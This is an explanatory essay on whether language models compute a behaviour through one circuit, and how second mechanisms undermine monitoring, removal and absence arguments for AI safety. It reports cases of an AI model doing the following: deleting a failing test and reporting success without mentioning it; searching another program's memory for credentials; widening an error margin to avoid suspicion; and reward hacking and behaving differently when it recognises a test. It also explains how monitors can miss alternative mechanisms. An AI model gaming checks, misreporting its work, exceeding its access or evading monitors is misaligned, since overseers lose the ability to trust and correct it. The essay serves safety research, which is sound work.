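# Searching for Dissimilar Solutions to Test Claims That a Model Computes a Behaviour in Only One Way

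## What it means to say a model computes a behaviour in only one way

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain how a neural network produces its behaviour by examining the computations inside it. Developers design the training procedure, but training determines the network's internal workings, which in almost all cases nobody understands. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes reverse engineering as breaking the network into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposal. The typical result is a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that, according to the researchers who found it, carries out one behaviour.

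Papers in the field usually refer to "the" circuit for a behaviour, as though there could be only one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, collected examples of this wording from several well-known papers and knew of no work on circuits that stated uniqueness as an assumption. The claim that a model computes a behaviour in only one way is a single-mechanism claim, and it is much stronger than the claim that a particular circuit can produce the behaviour. Some safety arguments need the stronger claim, but the usual methods for finding circuits give evidence for the weaker one.

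### A network as a graph

Most circuit research concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token. Attention heads and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) blocks read from this stream and add their results back to it. Attention heads mostly move information between token positions, while MLP blocks transform the information at each position separately.

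*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that, apart from some rescaling, the residual stream at any layer equals the initial representation of the text plus the sum of everything that heads and MLP blocks have written so far. A component in layer 9 can therefore read directly what a head wrote in layer 2. This lets us draw the network as a graph, with components as nodes and an edge wherever one component's output can reach another's input. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model that circuit researchers still use heavily, has 12 layers of 12 heads each and about 32,000 edges.

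A circuit is a piece of this graph, and a mechanism is the computation that produces the behaviour. Two different circuits may implement the same mechanism, just as two copies of a program stored in different places on a disk are the same program. The researcher also chooses which graph to use. Sharkey and colleagues point out that single neurons and single heads often respond to several unrelated things, so the parts that are easy to label may not be the parts in which the network computes.

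### How researchers find and check a circuit

The standard example is indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small continues with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, generated many such sentences from 15 templates and measured the logit difference, which is how much higher the model scores the right name than the wrong one. The difference averaged 3.56, and the model scored the right name higher 99.3% of the time.

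Researchers ablate components to see which ones matter. They replace a component's output with something uninformative, and the resulting drop in the score is the component's causal effect. The simplest replacement is zero, but later components may depend on a head's average output as a kind of constant, so zeroing the head can break more than intended. Wang and colleagues instead used average outputs over sentences with the same grammar and three unrelated names, which keeps the sentence structure but removes the information about which name appears twice. A third option, the interchange intervention, inserts the component's value from one other input. Researchers call this kind of substitution patching, and can apply it to a single edge as well as a whole component.

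These choices can reverse a conclusion. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) picked 12 neurons in a small language model that answers questions about capital cities. Zeroing them cut the model's margin for the right answer by 27%. Giving them the values they take on other capital questions changed almost nothing, because their outputs hardly vary from question to question. The model needs the steady signal these neurons supply, but Yavuz found no evidence that they carry information about any particular capital. A claim that a group of neurons matters, or that a rival group exists, is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the ablation used.

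Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They first found heads that copy a name into the answer, then heads that steer those away from the repeated name, then heads that detect the repetition. The finished circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. Its core algorithm lists the names, drops the one that occurs twice, and outputs the one that is left. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, later automated the search. Their program goes through the graph from output to input, patches one edge at a time, and permanently deletes the edge if the model's predictions shift by less than a set threshold. For another task, completing a year so that it comes after an earlier one, the program kept 68 of the 32,000 edges.

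A procedure like this returns one circuit per run, which doesn't show how many different circuits it could have returned. Conmy and colleagues noted a case in which the order of visiting the edges affected the result.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging a circuit. *M* denotes the whole model, *C* the circuit, and *F* the average score when everything outside a given part is ablated.

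Faithfulness measures how closely the circuit alone reproduces the model's behaviour, so a faithful circuit should have a small gap |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)|. The gap was 0.46 for the IOI circuit, which reached 87% of the model's score.

A circuit is complete if it contains everything the model uses to compute the behaviour. Removing any subset *K* of a complete circuit from both the circuit and the model should leave the two with similar scores.

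Minimality means that the circuit has no unnecessary components. Removing each component should noticeably change the score in at least one setting, possibly one where other components have already been removed.

A circuit can be faithful without being the only one that computes the behaviour. Wang and colleagues point out that if a model contains two separate, identical circuits and answers correctly when either one works, each is perfectly faithful on its own. They found something similar in GPT-2 small. When they ablated all the heads that copy the name into the answer, the score fell by only 5%, because other heads, which they named backup heads, copied it instead.

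Wang and colleagues introduced completeness to address this problem. In the two-circuit example, either circuit alone is incomplete because the model can still do the task without it. The two circuits together are faithful and complete because they include everything the model uses, and Wang and colleagues show that the pair is also minimal. The pair therefore meets all three criteria even though it contains two separate ways of doing the task, so finding a complete circuit doesn't establish how many ways the model has.

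Even when a circuit passes all three tests, a rival circuit can exist outside it, as a toy network in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) shows. The network takes two bits, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and combines the values of its six nodes by XOR, which outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. Node *v*₁ computes *x*₂, nodes *v*₂ and *v*₃ both compute *x*₁, nodes *v*₄ and *v*₅ both compute *x*₁ XOR *x*₂, and *v*₆ is always 0. The matching pairs cancel, so the output is *x*₂.

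The node *v*₁ alone gives the right output. So does the pair *v*₂ and *v*₄, because *x*₁ XOR (*x*₁ XOR *x*₂) is *x*₂. Hadad and colleagues use these two circuits to illustrate grades of minimality, and removing any part of either one breaks it. Both are also complete, because the nodes outside a faithful circuit in this network must cancel to zero, so removing the same nodes from the circuit and from the full network always leaves the same function. The two circuits therefore share no nodes and do different arithmetic, but each is faithful, complete and minimal.

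If we preferred the smallest circuit, we would pick *v*₁ here, but we could not use that rule to choose between circuits of the same size, such as the identical pair. Comparing sizes is also a strange way to settle a question of fact. Méloux and colleagues ask whether anyone should dismiss an entirely different explanation because it needs one more node.

Trained networks can also contain several circuits that reproduce the same behaviour. Méloux and colleagues trained a tiny network to compute XOR, enumerated its circuits, and found 85 that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports two sheaves for IOI in GPT-2 small. A sheaf is a circuit that still performs the task when everything outside it is set to zero, which is a harder test than replacing everything outside it with averages, as Wang and colleagues did. Both sheaves chose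 the right name every time. They had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared 96, which is 4.1% of the distinct edges in the two sheaves.

### Three different claims

"The model computes this in only one way" can mean at least three things, and evidence against one may not count against the others.

The narrowest claim is that a particular model has no second circuit for the behaviour. Another circuit in the same model refutes this if it passes the same quality test as the original and carries out a different mechanism. The two IOI sheaves seem to be such a case, though their 4.1% overlap shows only that their edges differ. The claim also depends on what it means for a model to "have" a circuit. Backup heads do little of this work until someone disables the main ones, so a defender of the claim could argue that they are spares and that the intact model uses one circuit. Chen and colleagues reject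 that reading of their own result and hold that several circuits coexist in normal operation. However, a sheaf's perfect score shows what its edges can do alone, and further evidence is needed to show that the intact model relies on them.

A broader claim is that the model uses the same mechanism on every relevant input. A single input on which the model still shows the behaviour but computes it differently would refute this. Circuit scores are poor at revealing such inputs because they are usually averages over a dataset that the researchers wrote. For instance, when Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentions Mary a second time, GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name 23% of the time. Those errors don't refute the claim, because the behaviour is absent. The other 77% of cases might, because the model still gets the name right without the cue it normally relies on, which is that only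 one name is repeated. Wang and colleagues did not work out how it does this.

Whether a model computes a behaviour in only one way may also depend on the level of detail examined. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits of whole components stay consistent across a task's inputs, but few of the same neurons recur. The consistency of the component circuits means less than it seems to, because circuits for different tasks also overlap heavily, and ablating one harms performance on other tasks as much as on its own.

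The most ambitious claim is that any model trained to produce the behaviour would compute it in the same way. A single trained model with the same behaviour but a different mechanism would refute it. Barez and colleagues distinguish two versions of the underlying idea, which the field calls universality. In the weak version, separately trained models arrive at the same algorithms but may encode them differently. In the strong version, their internal representations also converge. Barez and colleagues find the weak version better supported, because attention patterns and circuits recur across models. This recurrence does not show that every model would use the same mechanism. When Wang and colleagues took a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, they found that some of the heads that directly influence the answer attended to neither of the two names. This suggests a different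 mechanism but does not demonstrate one.

### One counterexample against many failed searches

All three are universal claims that no alternative exists anywhere in some large space of circuits, inputs or models. One genuine counterexample refutes such a claim, however rare it is and however odd the method that found it. When someone reports a counterexample, people argue about whether it is genuine, which depends on whether the alternative passed the same test and whether it is really a different mechanism.

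A search that finds nothing is much harder to interpret than one that finds an alternative, because either no alternative exists or the search was too weak to find it. The result supports the claim only in proportion to the search's detection power, which is the probability that it would find an alternative if one existed.

Wang and colleagues ran into this when they checked whether their own circuit was complete. A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test, so they sampled. They found no serious gap between the circuit and the model when they tested ten random subsets, or when they removed whole classes of heads, one class at a time. They then built subsets one component at a time, choosing each addition to make the gap as large as possible, and reached a gap of 3.09 on a task where the model's entire score is 3.56. The first two searches were too weak to find this gap,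 and on their own would have made the circuit look complete.

Exhaustive search can establish whether separate solutions exist, but only among the components it covers. In a second experiment, Yavuz gave three small language models questions that take two steps of recall, chose 12 neurons per question that could switch the model's answer, and tested all 4,096 subsets of them. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group switched the answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each switch it alone. In the other 11, no such pair existed. This is certain for those 12 neurons under that intervention, but the search did not cover the many thousands of other neurons.

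Testing a single-mechanism claim therefore requires searching hard for a second mechanism. Ordinary circuit discovery stops once it finds one good circuit. Diversity-seeking search, a separate line of research, keeps many solutions that all pass a quality test and differ by a chosen measure. Few studies yet combine the two. In November 2026, Yavuz identified only two close precedents on uniqueness, the papers by Méloux and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues. Méloux and colleagues could enumerate circuits because their networks were tiny. Chen and colleagues instead found the second IOI sheaf in GPT-2 small by penalising each new search for reusing edges that an earlier search had selected.

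## Which safety arguments depend on a single mechanism

Whether a model has one mechanism for a behaviour or several matters much more for safety when the behaviour is deception or sabotage than when it is GPT-2 small picking the right name, because people use evidence about a model's internals to argue that the model is safe. In a monitoring argument, they claim that an internal signal will fire whenever the behaviour occurs. In a removal argument, they claim that the behaviour is gone because someone ablated its circuit or trained it away. In an absence argument, they claim that a model has no harmful mechanism because researchers inspected it and found none. A second mechanism can invalidate any of these arguments, but each relies on there being a single mechanism at a different step in its reasoning.

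### Monitoring

Suppose the model can produce the behaviour through two mechanisms, and a monitor reads a signal that belongs to one of them. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the shares of cases that each mechanism produces, and *r*₁ and *r*₂ the fractions of those cases in which the signal fires. The monitor then catches a fraction *R* = *p*₁*r*₁ + *p*₂*r*₂ of all cases.

A test on known examples measures *R* only for the mix of mechanisms in those examples. If the signal fires in 99% of cases of the first kind and 10% of the second, and the second kind makes up 5% of the test set, the monitor appears to catch about 95% of cases. If the second kind makes up half the cases in real use, it catches about 55%.

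A monitoring argument therefore depends on the claim that every mechanism the model uses on relevant inputs passes through the monitored signal. This is slightly weaker than claiming that the model uses the same mechanism on every relevant input, because several mechanisms could all pass through that signal.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports monitoring of this kind. Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's internal state as a combination of a few directions called features, each of which ideally stands for one concept. It chose features for concepts such as deception and reward hacking (earning the reward without doing the task as intended), then sampled transcripts from training and flagged those in which a feature's peak activation exceeded the 99th percentile of a reference set. Claude models sorted the flagged transcripts,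 and people read the most worrying ones. In one of them, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the file system for the criteria for grading its work.

Anthropic concluded that such monitoring can be useful during training. A few good catches support that conclusion, which doesn't assume that the model computes a behaviour in only one way. The claim that unflagged transcripts are clean would require that assumption, and another of Anthropic's cases shows why this claim is harder to support. The model was told to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke a sixth test, so it deleted that test's file and reported success without mentioning the deletion.

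Anthropic examined this episode with a second tool, an activation verbaliser, which is a version of the model trained to describe internal states in words. Its descriptions referred to a grader on roughly 10% of tokens, but Anthropic found no autoencoder feature for awareness of a grader. The verbaliser can invent details, but Anthropic trusted it here because the theme recurred so often, and suspected that the autoencoder was too small to have learned the feature. The feature was therefore probably missing because of the autoencoder's limits rather than because the model used a second mechanism, but someone monitoring only the features would have seen no sign of grader awareness in either case.

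Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, raises a related worry about emotion vectors, which are directions in the model's internal state that correlate with concepts such as desperation or calm. Anthropic reported these vectors for destructive actions and for cheating after repeated failure, but reported only autoencoder features and verbaliser output for two episodes in which the model concealed what it had done. Peiris proposes running the emotion probes on those episodes too. If the probes stay flat while the concealment features are active, a monitor based on emotion vectors would miss some of the most serious behaviour Anthropic reported.

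Peiris also cites an earlier experiment by Sofroniew and colleagues on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which amplifying the "desperation" vector and steering away from "calm" both increased reward hacking. The text was composed under the first intervention and visibly agitated under the second, so anyone watching for agitation would have caught only the second. This shows that one behaviour can come with very different outward signs. It doesn't establish two mechanisms, because both interventions could feed into the same later computation.

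### Removal

Someone who ablates a circuit and concludes that the behaviour is gone must assume that this particular model has no second circuit for it. This is the narrowest single-mechanism claim, but it has to cover idle circuits too, because removing the main circuit can bring them into use, as happens with the backup heads in GPT-2 small.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter language model. They ablated one attention layer at a time while the model completed factual statements, and measured how much each later layer contributed directly to the answer's score. After an ablation, a later attention layer often contributed more, partly compensating for the ablated one. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the leading answer's score, also lowered it less. The model was trained without dropout, a technique that encourages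 redundancy by randomly disabling parts of a network during training, so dropout can't explain the compensation.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual heads in several model families, using ordinary training text instead of a chosen task. They found that self-repair was widespread but incomplete, varied greatly between prompts, and sometimes raised the score above its original value. Some of the repair came from the rescaling of the residual stream just before the output, not from a spare circuit. Removing a head changes that scale, which alone could restore up to 30% of the head's direct effect. So a small drop after an ablation is a reason to look for a second mechanism, but it doesn't prove that one exists.

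Developers more often train a behaviour away than ablate it. If the behaviour then stops appearing in tests, that is good evidence that it won't appear on similar inputs, whatever happened inside the model. For inputs unlike those tested, the mechanism matters. If training disabled the only circuit that produces the behaviour, the behaviour should be gone on those inputs too, but if there were two circuits and training disabled one, the other may still operate under conditions the tests didn't include.

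A drop in bad behaviour can also have more than one cause. In one episode, Mythos Preview lacked the credentials to sign a code change and searched for them in another program's memory. Anthropic replayed the episode while steering the model, which means adding or subtracting a chosen direction in its residual stream. Subtracting the feature for "unsafe and risky code" made the model search for credentials less often and try ordinary methods instead. Adding a moderate amount of the same feature also reduced the search, but because the model more often refused the task as unsafe. Anthropic could distinguish the two causes because it counted refusals separately. In some other settings, adding a moderate amount of a feature increased the misbehaviour, and refusals replaced it only at higher strengths.

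Anthropic also found that the effects of individual features often changed during training. A removal argument that relies on a circuit found before further training therefore needs evidence that the circuit still has the same function afterwards.

### Suppressing the recognition of being tested

The most instructive case in the Mythos Preview card is a kind of removal experiment in which Anthropic targeted a suspected reason for good behaviour instead of a bad behaviour. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, good test results are little evidence of how it behaves otherwise. Anthropic therefore wanted to know how often the model internally treated a situation as a test, and how weakening that recognition affected its behaviour.

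Anthropic's automated audits are simulated scenarios in which an AI investigator tries to draw out bad behaviour. Anthropic applied the verbaliser at the marker that opens each of the model's turns in these audits. It found no sign of test awareness in 83.0% of turns, ambiguous signs in 9.4%, and awareness in 7.6%. In most of the turns that showed awareness, the model never mentioned a test. For comparison, Anthropic checked about 2,700 turns of internal coding work and found hidden awareness in seven.

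For the second question, Anthropic used an early version of the model and three vectors. The first came from pairs of prompts in which an agent either does or doesn't recognise a test. The second contrasted monitored and unmonitored outputs, and the third contrasted agents that do and don't behave differently when observed. Anthropic subtracted each vector at every layer, at about the greatest strength that didn't produce strange output. As controls, it used vectors from irrelevant pairs, such as a train arriving at or leaving a station.

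The model then mentioned less often that it was being tested, and its average score for misaligned behaviour rose moderately. The largest rise was in cooperation with human misuse, with smaller rises in cooperation with harmful system prompts and deception of users. No transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. Anthropic saw limited effects on power-seeking and self-preservation. Even with the vectors subtracted, the model misbehaved less than Anthropic's previous models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, did without steering.

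Anthropic concluded that suppressing these representations modestly increased some forms of misbehaviour. This conclusion needs no uniqueness assumption, because one causal route from the vectors to the behaviour is enough to produce an effect. A reader might draw the more reassuring conclusion that the model would behave almost as well if it never recognised a test. That conclusion does need a uniqueness assumption, namely that the model had no other way of representing the test that survived the subtraction and still influenced its behaviour.

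Anthropic's evidence on this point is that the model less often mentioned being tested. But most of the test awareness in its audits was unspoken, and this evidence doesn't show how much of that remained. If much of it remained, the experiment understated the effect of test awareness. The experiment could also have overstated the effect, because a vector built from prompts about tests and monitoring may carry a more general caution. Removing that caution could increase cooperation with misuse without changing test awareness. The control vectors rule out the possibility that any disturbance of that size would have the same effect, but not this one.

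Newer documents give the issue more weight but don't settle it. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 places white-box analyses (those that look inside the model) under the reliability of the alignment assessment, as a check on whether the behavioural results can be trusted. By November, Anthropic had a different measure for Mythos 5.2, in which an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript and a judge scored whether test awareness had shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts met that standard, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models.

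That is a much stronger claim than "the model represents a test", but it depends on a judge's interpretation of the evidence. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, test awareness changes the model's behaviour.

A simpler experiment avoids the uniqueness problem. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a prompt, telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell from 57% to 53%. A sentence in the prompt can act through every representation of testing that the model has, so nobody needs to locate them first. peralice calls the work very tentative. It also shows only how a model behaves when told explicitly that it is being tested, not how it would behave with no suspicion of testing,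 which Anthropic's subtraction was meant to approximate.

### Absence

Inspectors generally search for mechanisms they already know how to recognise. For example, they may build a deception detector from examples of deceptive text and then run it on a new model. If they find nothing and conclude that the model has no deceptive mechanism, they are assuming that the detector would pick up any such mechanism. The broadest single-mechanism claim, that every model trained to show a behaviour computes it in the same way, would justify this assumption if true. Without that claim, inspectors need evidence that their tools can also detect other mechanisms.

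The Mythos Preview card contains a small absence argument of this kind. The model had instructions not to read certain database records, which held the answer to its task. While fixing an unrelated problem, it wrote an overly broad search that returned the answer. It submitted that answer and widened the stated margin of error to avoid looking suspicious. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, which Anthropic took to suggest that the search was an accident.

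That may well be right. Features for cheating became strongly active once the answer was on screen, so the tool could evidently detect something relevant. But the inference assumes that an intention to find the answer would have activated those same features. In the deleted-test episode, Anthropic declined to make the same kind of inference about grader awareness, because the verbaliser had found signs of it that did not show up in the features.

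Arguments about the model as a whole rest on much more than inspection. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) judges the risk from Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". It bases this judgement on experience with earlier models, monitoring of training, behavioural audits, tests of the model's ability to act covertly, and security controls. It cites a "limited amount" of white-box work as further reassurance when it discusses whether earlier models could have hidden misaligned goals for months.

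Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out the argument as numbered claims. One is that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. Anthropic supports this claim with experience of prior models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, a review of the training actually used, and the alignment assessment. One limitation the report lists is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

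An undiscovered second mechanism would weaken an argument like this without destroying it, because inspection is only one of several supports. These supports are not fully independent, though. A model that recognises tests could distort the audits, and white-box work has to find hidden test awareness, among other things. In September Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm due to misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. It therefore based the change on observed behaviour rather than a newly found circuit.

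### The pragmatic reply

One response is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it predicts what a model will do and lets people control it. This view has become more popular as attempts to reverse-engineer whole models have disappointed. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) describes a "pragmatic turn" at Google DeepMind, which Neel Nanda and colleagues set out in December 2025. The background included a series of results in which sparse autoencoders did worse on practical tasks than linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal states.

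An exchange over interchange interventions shows that controlling a model's output by changing its internal state doesn't necessarily explain how the model normally computes that output. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) considered two perpendicular unit vectors, *a* and *b*, in a model's internal state. The state along *a* varies with some fact about the input, such as which name comes first, but has no effect on the output. The state along *b* affects the output but normally stays constant, so they call *b* dormant.

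The direction halfway between them is *v* = (*a* + *b*)/√2, and we can copy the state's component along *v* from one input into the run on another. If the two inputs differ by *d* along *a* and not at all along *b*, the copy shifts the state by (*d*/2)(*a* + *b*). This moves the state by *d*/2 along the dormant direction *b*, so the output changes as though the model had read the name from *v*, which it does not do in normal operation. Makelov and colleagues showed this effect in the IOI task and in factual recall, and called it an interpretability illusion.

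Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied that this definition is too broad, because it also counts some intuitive and desirable explanations as illusions. They attributed the practical examples to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their interventions. Neither side was arguing about uniqueness as such, and the definition remains open to dispute. But the arithmetic is a good test of the pragmatic reply, since *v* does give control over the output.

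For steering, it may be enough that pushing along *v* reliably changes the output with tolerable side effects. If so, the role of *v* in the intact model hardly matters.

*v* is useful for monitoring only under conditions like those in the tests. Its reading follows the name through *a*, which does not affect the output. The monitor will predict well as long as *a* and the pathway the model actually uses vary together. If they stop varying together on new inputs, the behaviour can change while the reading stays the same. The pragmatic reply therefore works when users can keep checking the monitor against new cases of the behaviour, but it is weak for rare or concealed behaviour, where they have few cases to check.

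Removal arguments need more than control, because a mechanism that can turn a behaviour on or off may not be the only one that can. Ablating *v* may lower the score by disturbing the dormant direction, but it leaves intact the pathway that normally carries the name. The reply helps absence arguments even less, because nobody can use an undiscovered mechanism to predict or control behaviour.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, want developers to list the simplifications in a safety argument and show that each is "true enough" for the decision at hand. The claim that a model computes a behaviour in only one way can be true enough for choosing where to steer the model without being true enough to justify releasing it because nobody found a harmful circuit.

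### The dispute over assurance

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared the goal of interpretability to a brain scan for AI models and hoped that by 2027 it would reliably detect most of their problems. Nanda answered the same year, in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, that neither interpretability nor behavioural testing seems likely to become highly reliable, and that interpretability is better used as one of several layers of defence.

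Seth and Sankarapu agree with parts of both positions. Their main argument against relying on behaviour alone is that a model that hides a property during testing produces the same results as one that never had it. Internal evidence can sometimes distinguish the two when more testing of the same kind can't. They cite an auditing game in which teams with interpretability tools were clearly better at uncovering a hidden objective than a team without access to the model's data. They also cite probes that caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses in realistic scenarios and falsely flagged 1% of honest ones. Still, they don't think interpretability is mature enough to verify such claims on its own.

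One proposed trial would have developers support a specific claim with three kinds of evidence. For a claim that the model reliably refuses to help with bioweapons, a probe would have to recognise the relevant prompts. Ablating the identified components would have to reduce refusals by at least 1.5 standard deviations. A comparison of the model before and after safety training would have to show that the probe's direction or the circuit emerged during that training. An independent party would reproduce each result in a secure computing environment.

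Seth and Sankarapu think the strongest objection is that this would replace weak behavioural assurance with weak mechanistic assurance, because a probe can work, or an ablation can have the predicted effect, without identifying what matters for safety. They answer that three independent methods are less likely to mislead than one. Using three methods gives reasonable protection against a mistake about the circuit under examination. But all three examine the mechanism the developer has already identified, so they could all succeed while a second circuit went unnoticed.

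How much a second mechanism matters for safety depends on whether the behaviour is wanted. A second mechanism for refusing dangerous requests makes a model safer, but it could also cause the model to fail the proposed audit, because it would keep refusals high after the ablation. If a model has two mechanisms for deceiving people, it could still deceive them through one while the other is monitored.

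The proposed trial covers only claims of the form "the model reliably does this in that context", which an auditor can check on new examples. It does not cover a bare claim that a model has no hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu accept that the trial may fail even for the claims it covers. If it does, they want governments to ask developers to substantiate narrower safety claims.

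## How a search for dissimilar solutions works

Most algorithms for diversity-seeking search come from evolutionary computation and robotics, where engineers often want several good designs instead of one.

Every such search has four parts: a space of candidates, such as all the subsets of a network's nodes; a quality test, which for circuits is usually a minimum faithfulness; a measure of how different two candidates are; and a way to produce new candidates, such as making random changes to old ones.

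### A network small enough to search by hand

The six-node XOR network from Hadad and colleagues is small enough to check completely. Its nodes *v*₁ to *v*₆ compute, in order, *x*₂, *x*₁, *x*₁, *x*₁ XOR *x*₂, *x*₁ XOR *x*₂ and 0, and the XOR of all six is *x*₂. A circuit is any subset of the nodes, and it passes the quality test if it outputs *x*₂ on all four inputs.

There are 2⁶ = 64 subsets. Two copies of the same value cancel under XOR, so a subset outputs *x*₂ in only two cases:

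- It contains *v*₁, both or neither of *v*₂ and *v*₃, and both or neither of *v*₄ and *v*₅.
- It omits *v*₁ and contains exactly one of *v*₂ and *v*₃ and exactly one of *v*₄ and *v*₅.

Each case covers four combinations of the first five nodes. Each combination is faithful with or without *v*₆, which doubles the total to 16 circuits.

Greedy removal, the basis of many circuit discovery methods, finds just one of them:

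```
C ← all nodes
for each node v, in a chosen order:
    if C without v still passes the quality test:
        remove v from C
return C
```

Suppose we try removing each node in order, from *v*₁ to *v*₆. Without *v*₁, everything else cancels and the output is 0, so *v*₁ stays. Removing *v*₂ or *v*₃ leaves an unpaired *x*₁, and removing *v*₄ or *v*₅ leaves an unpaired *x*₁ XOR *x*₂, so only *v*₆ can be removed. The result is a five-node circuit in which every node looks necessary, although *v*₁ alone would be enough. Hadad and colleagues call *v*₁ the one essential node in this circuit, but removing any of the five breaks it, and the pair *v*₂ and *v*₄ works without *v*₁.

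Greedy removal fails here because adding *v*₂ to the faithful circuit {*v*₁} makes it unfaithful. Hadad and colleagues prove that if adding nodes never made a faithful circuit unfaithful, greedy removal would always end at a circuit with no smaller faithful circuit inside it.

### Random restarts

The simplest way to look for a second solution is to run the same procedure again from a different random starting point. For greedy removal, we could shuffle the order in which we try removing nodes. In the XOR network, all 720 orders return the same five-node circuit, because *v*₆ is the only node that any run can remove.

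If one run has probability *q* of reaching a particular alternative, then *n* independent runs reach it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. With *q* at 1%, the chance that at least one of 32 runs reaches it is a little over a quarter. If the procedure always leads to another solution, *q* is zero and restarting it will never find the alternative.

This happens in trained networks too. In *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021) built each image from four blocks, which showed a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a photographed object. In the training images, any one block was enough to predict the label. They trained 32 networks from different random seeds and repeated the experiment five times. Every network relied on the handwritten digit alone, and scored at about chance when only one of the other blocks was informative. The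 same kind of network could learn the other blocks, reaching 69% to 90% accuracy when only one of those blocks predicted the label in training.

Restarts can also find more distinct solutions than a method designed to seek diversity. Fu, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information*, trained sets of four policies (learned strategies) for each of three simulated football scenarios and counted the distinct passing routes. Restarting training from different random seeds produced 2.7, 1.7 and 2.0 routes on average. Their own diversity-seeking method produced 3.0 in each scenario, but an older diversity-seeking method, SMERL, produced 1.3, 1.3 and 1.0, fewer than restarts in every scenario. Anyone who reports a diversity-seeking search should therefore compare it with restarts that use the same amount of computation.

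### Novelty search

Rewarding progress towards a goal can lead a search into a dead end. Lehman and Stanley (2011) showed this in *Abandoning Objectives* with simulated robots in a maze whose cul-de-sacs led towards the exit. A search that rewarded robots for finishing near the exit got stuck in the cul-de-sacs. Novelty search instead rewards a robot for finishing where few earlier robots have finished, regardless of its distance from the exit.

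It scores a candidate *x* by its average distance to its *k* nearest neighbours:

ρ(*x*) = (1/*k*) Σ dist(*x*, μᵢ)

Here μᵢ is the *i*-th nearest neighbour, drawn from the current population and an archive of earlier candidates that were novel when they appeared. The archive makes the search less likely to return to places it has already visited.

```
population ← random candidates; archive ← empty
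repeat:
    for each x in population:
        compute ρ(x)
        if ρ(x) exceeds a threshold: add x to archive
        if x passes the quality test: record x as a solution
    population ← altered copies of the most novel candidates
```

In 39 of 40 runs on the harder of two mazes, novelty search produced a robot that reached the exit. Rewarding closeness to the exit succeeded in 3 runs, and selecting robots at random succeeded in 4.

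This search doesn't use the quality test to decide where to look, which is a serious weakness when most new candidates are useless. Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the maze, so robots could always end up somewhere new by wandering off in a slightly different direction. Novelty search then succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, though rewarding closeness to the goal did no better, succeeding in 2. Most subsets of a large network probably don't perform the task at all, so a search there could also keep finding candidates that are new but useless.

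### MAP-Elites

*Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes a search that combines novelty with quality by keeping the best candidate of each kind. The user chooses a few features, such as a robot's height and weight, and divides their possible values into a grid. Each cell holds the best candidate found with those feature values, called its elite.

```
map ← empty grid; place some random candidates in their cells
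repeat:
    x ← a randomly chosen elite
    y ← altered copy of x
    c ← the cell that matches y's features
    if c is empty or y scores higher than its elite:
        put y in c
```

Candidates compete only within their cell, so a fast, light robot can't displace a slower, heavy one. The candidates can be almost anything we can alter and score, including prompts. In *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, Samvelyan (2024) evolved varied prompts that elicit undesirable outputs from language models.

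Mouret and Clune tested MAP-Elites on small neural networks that detect patterns, using the networks' connection cost and modularity as features. In 20 runs of each method, MAP-Elites found better networks and filled more cells than ordinary evolution, a version of novelty search, or random sampling. Mouret and Clune also traced the ancestry of four elites and found that the lineages often passed through distant parts of the map, so a candidate in one region can lead to a good one elsewhere.

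Mouret and Clune say a cell may stay empty either because no candidate has the cell's features or because the search failed to produce one. The finished map looks the same in both cases, so an empty cell is weak evidence that no solution has those features.

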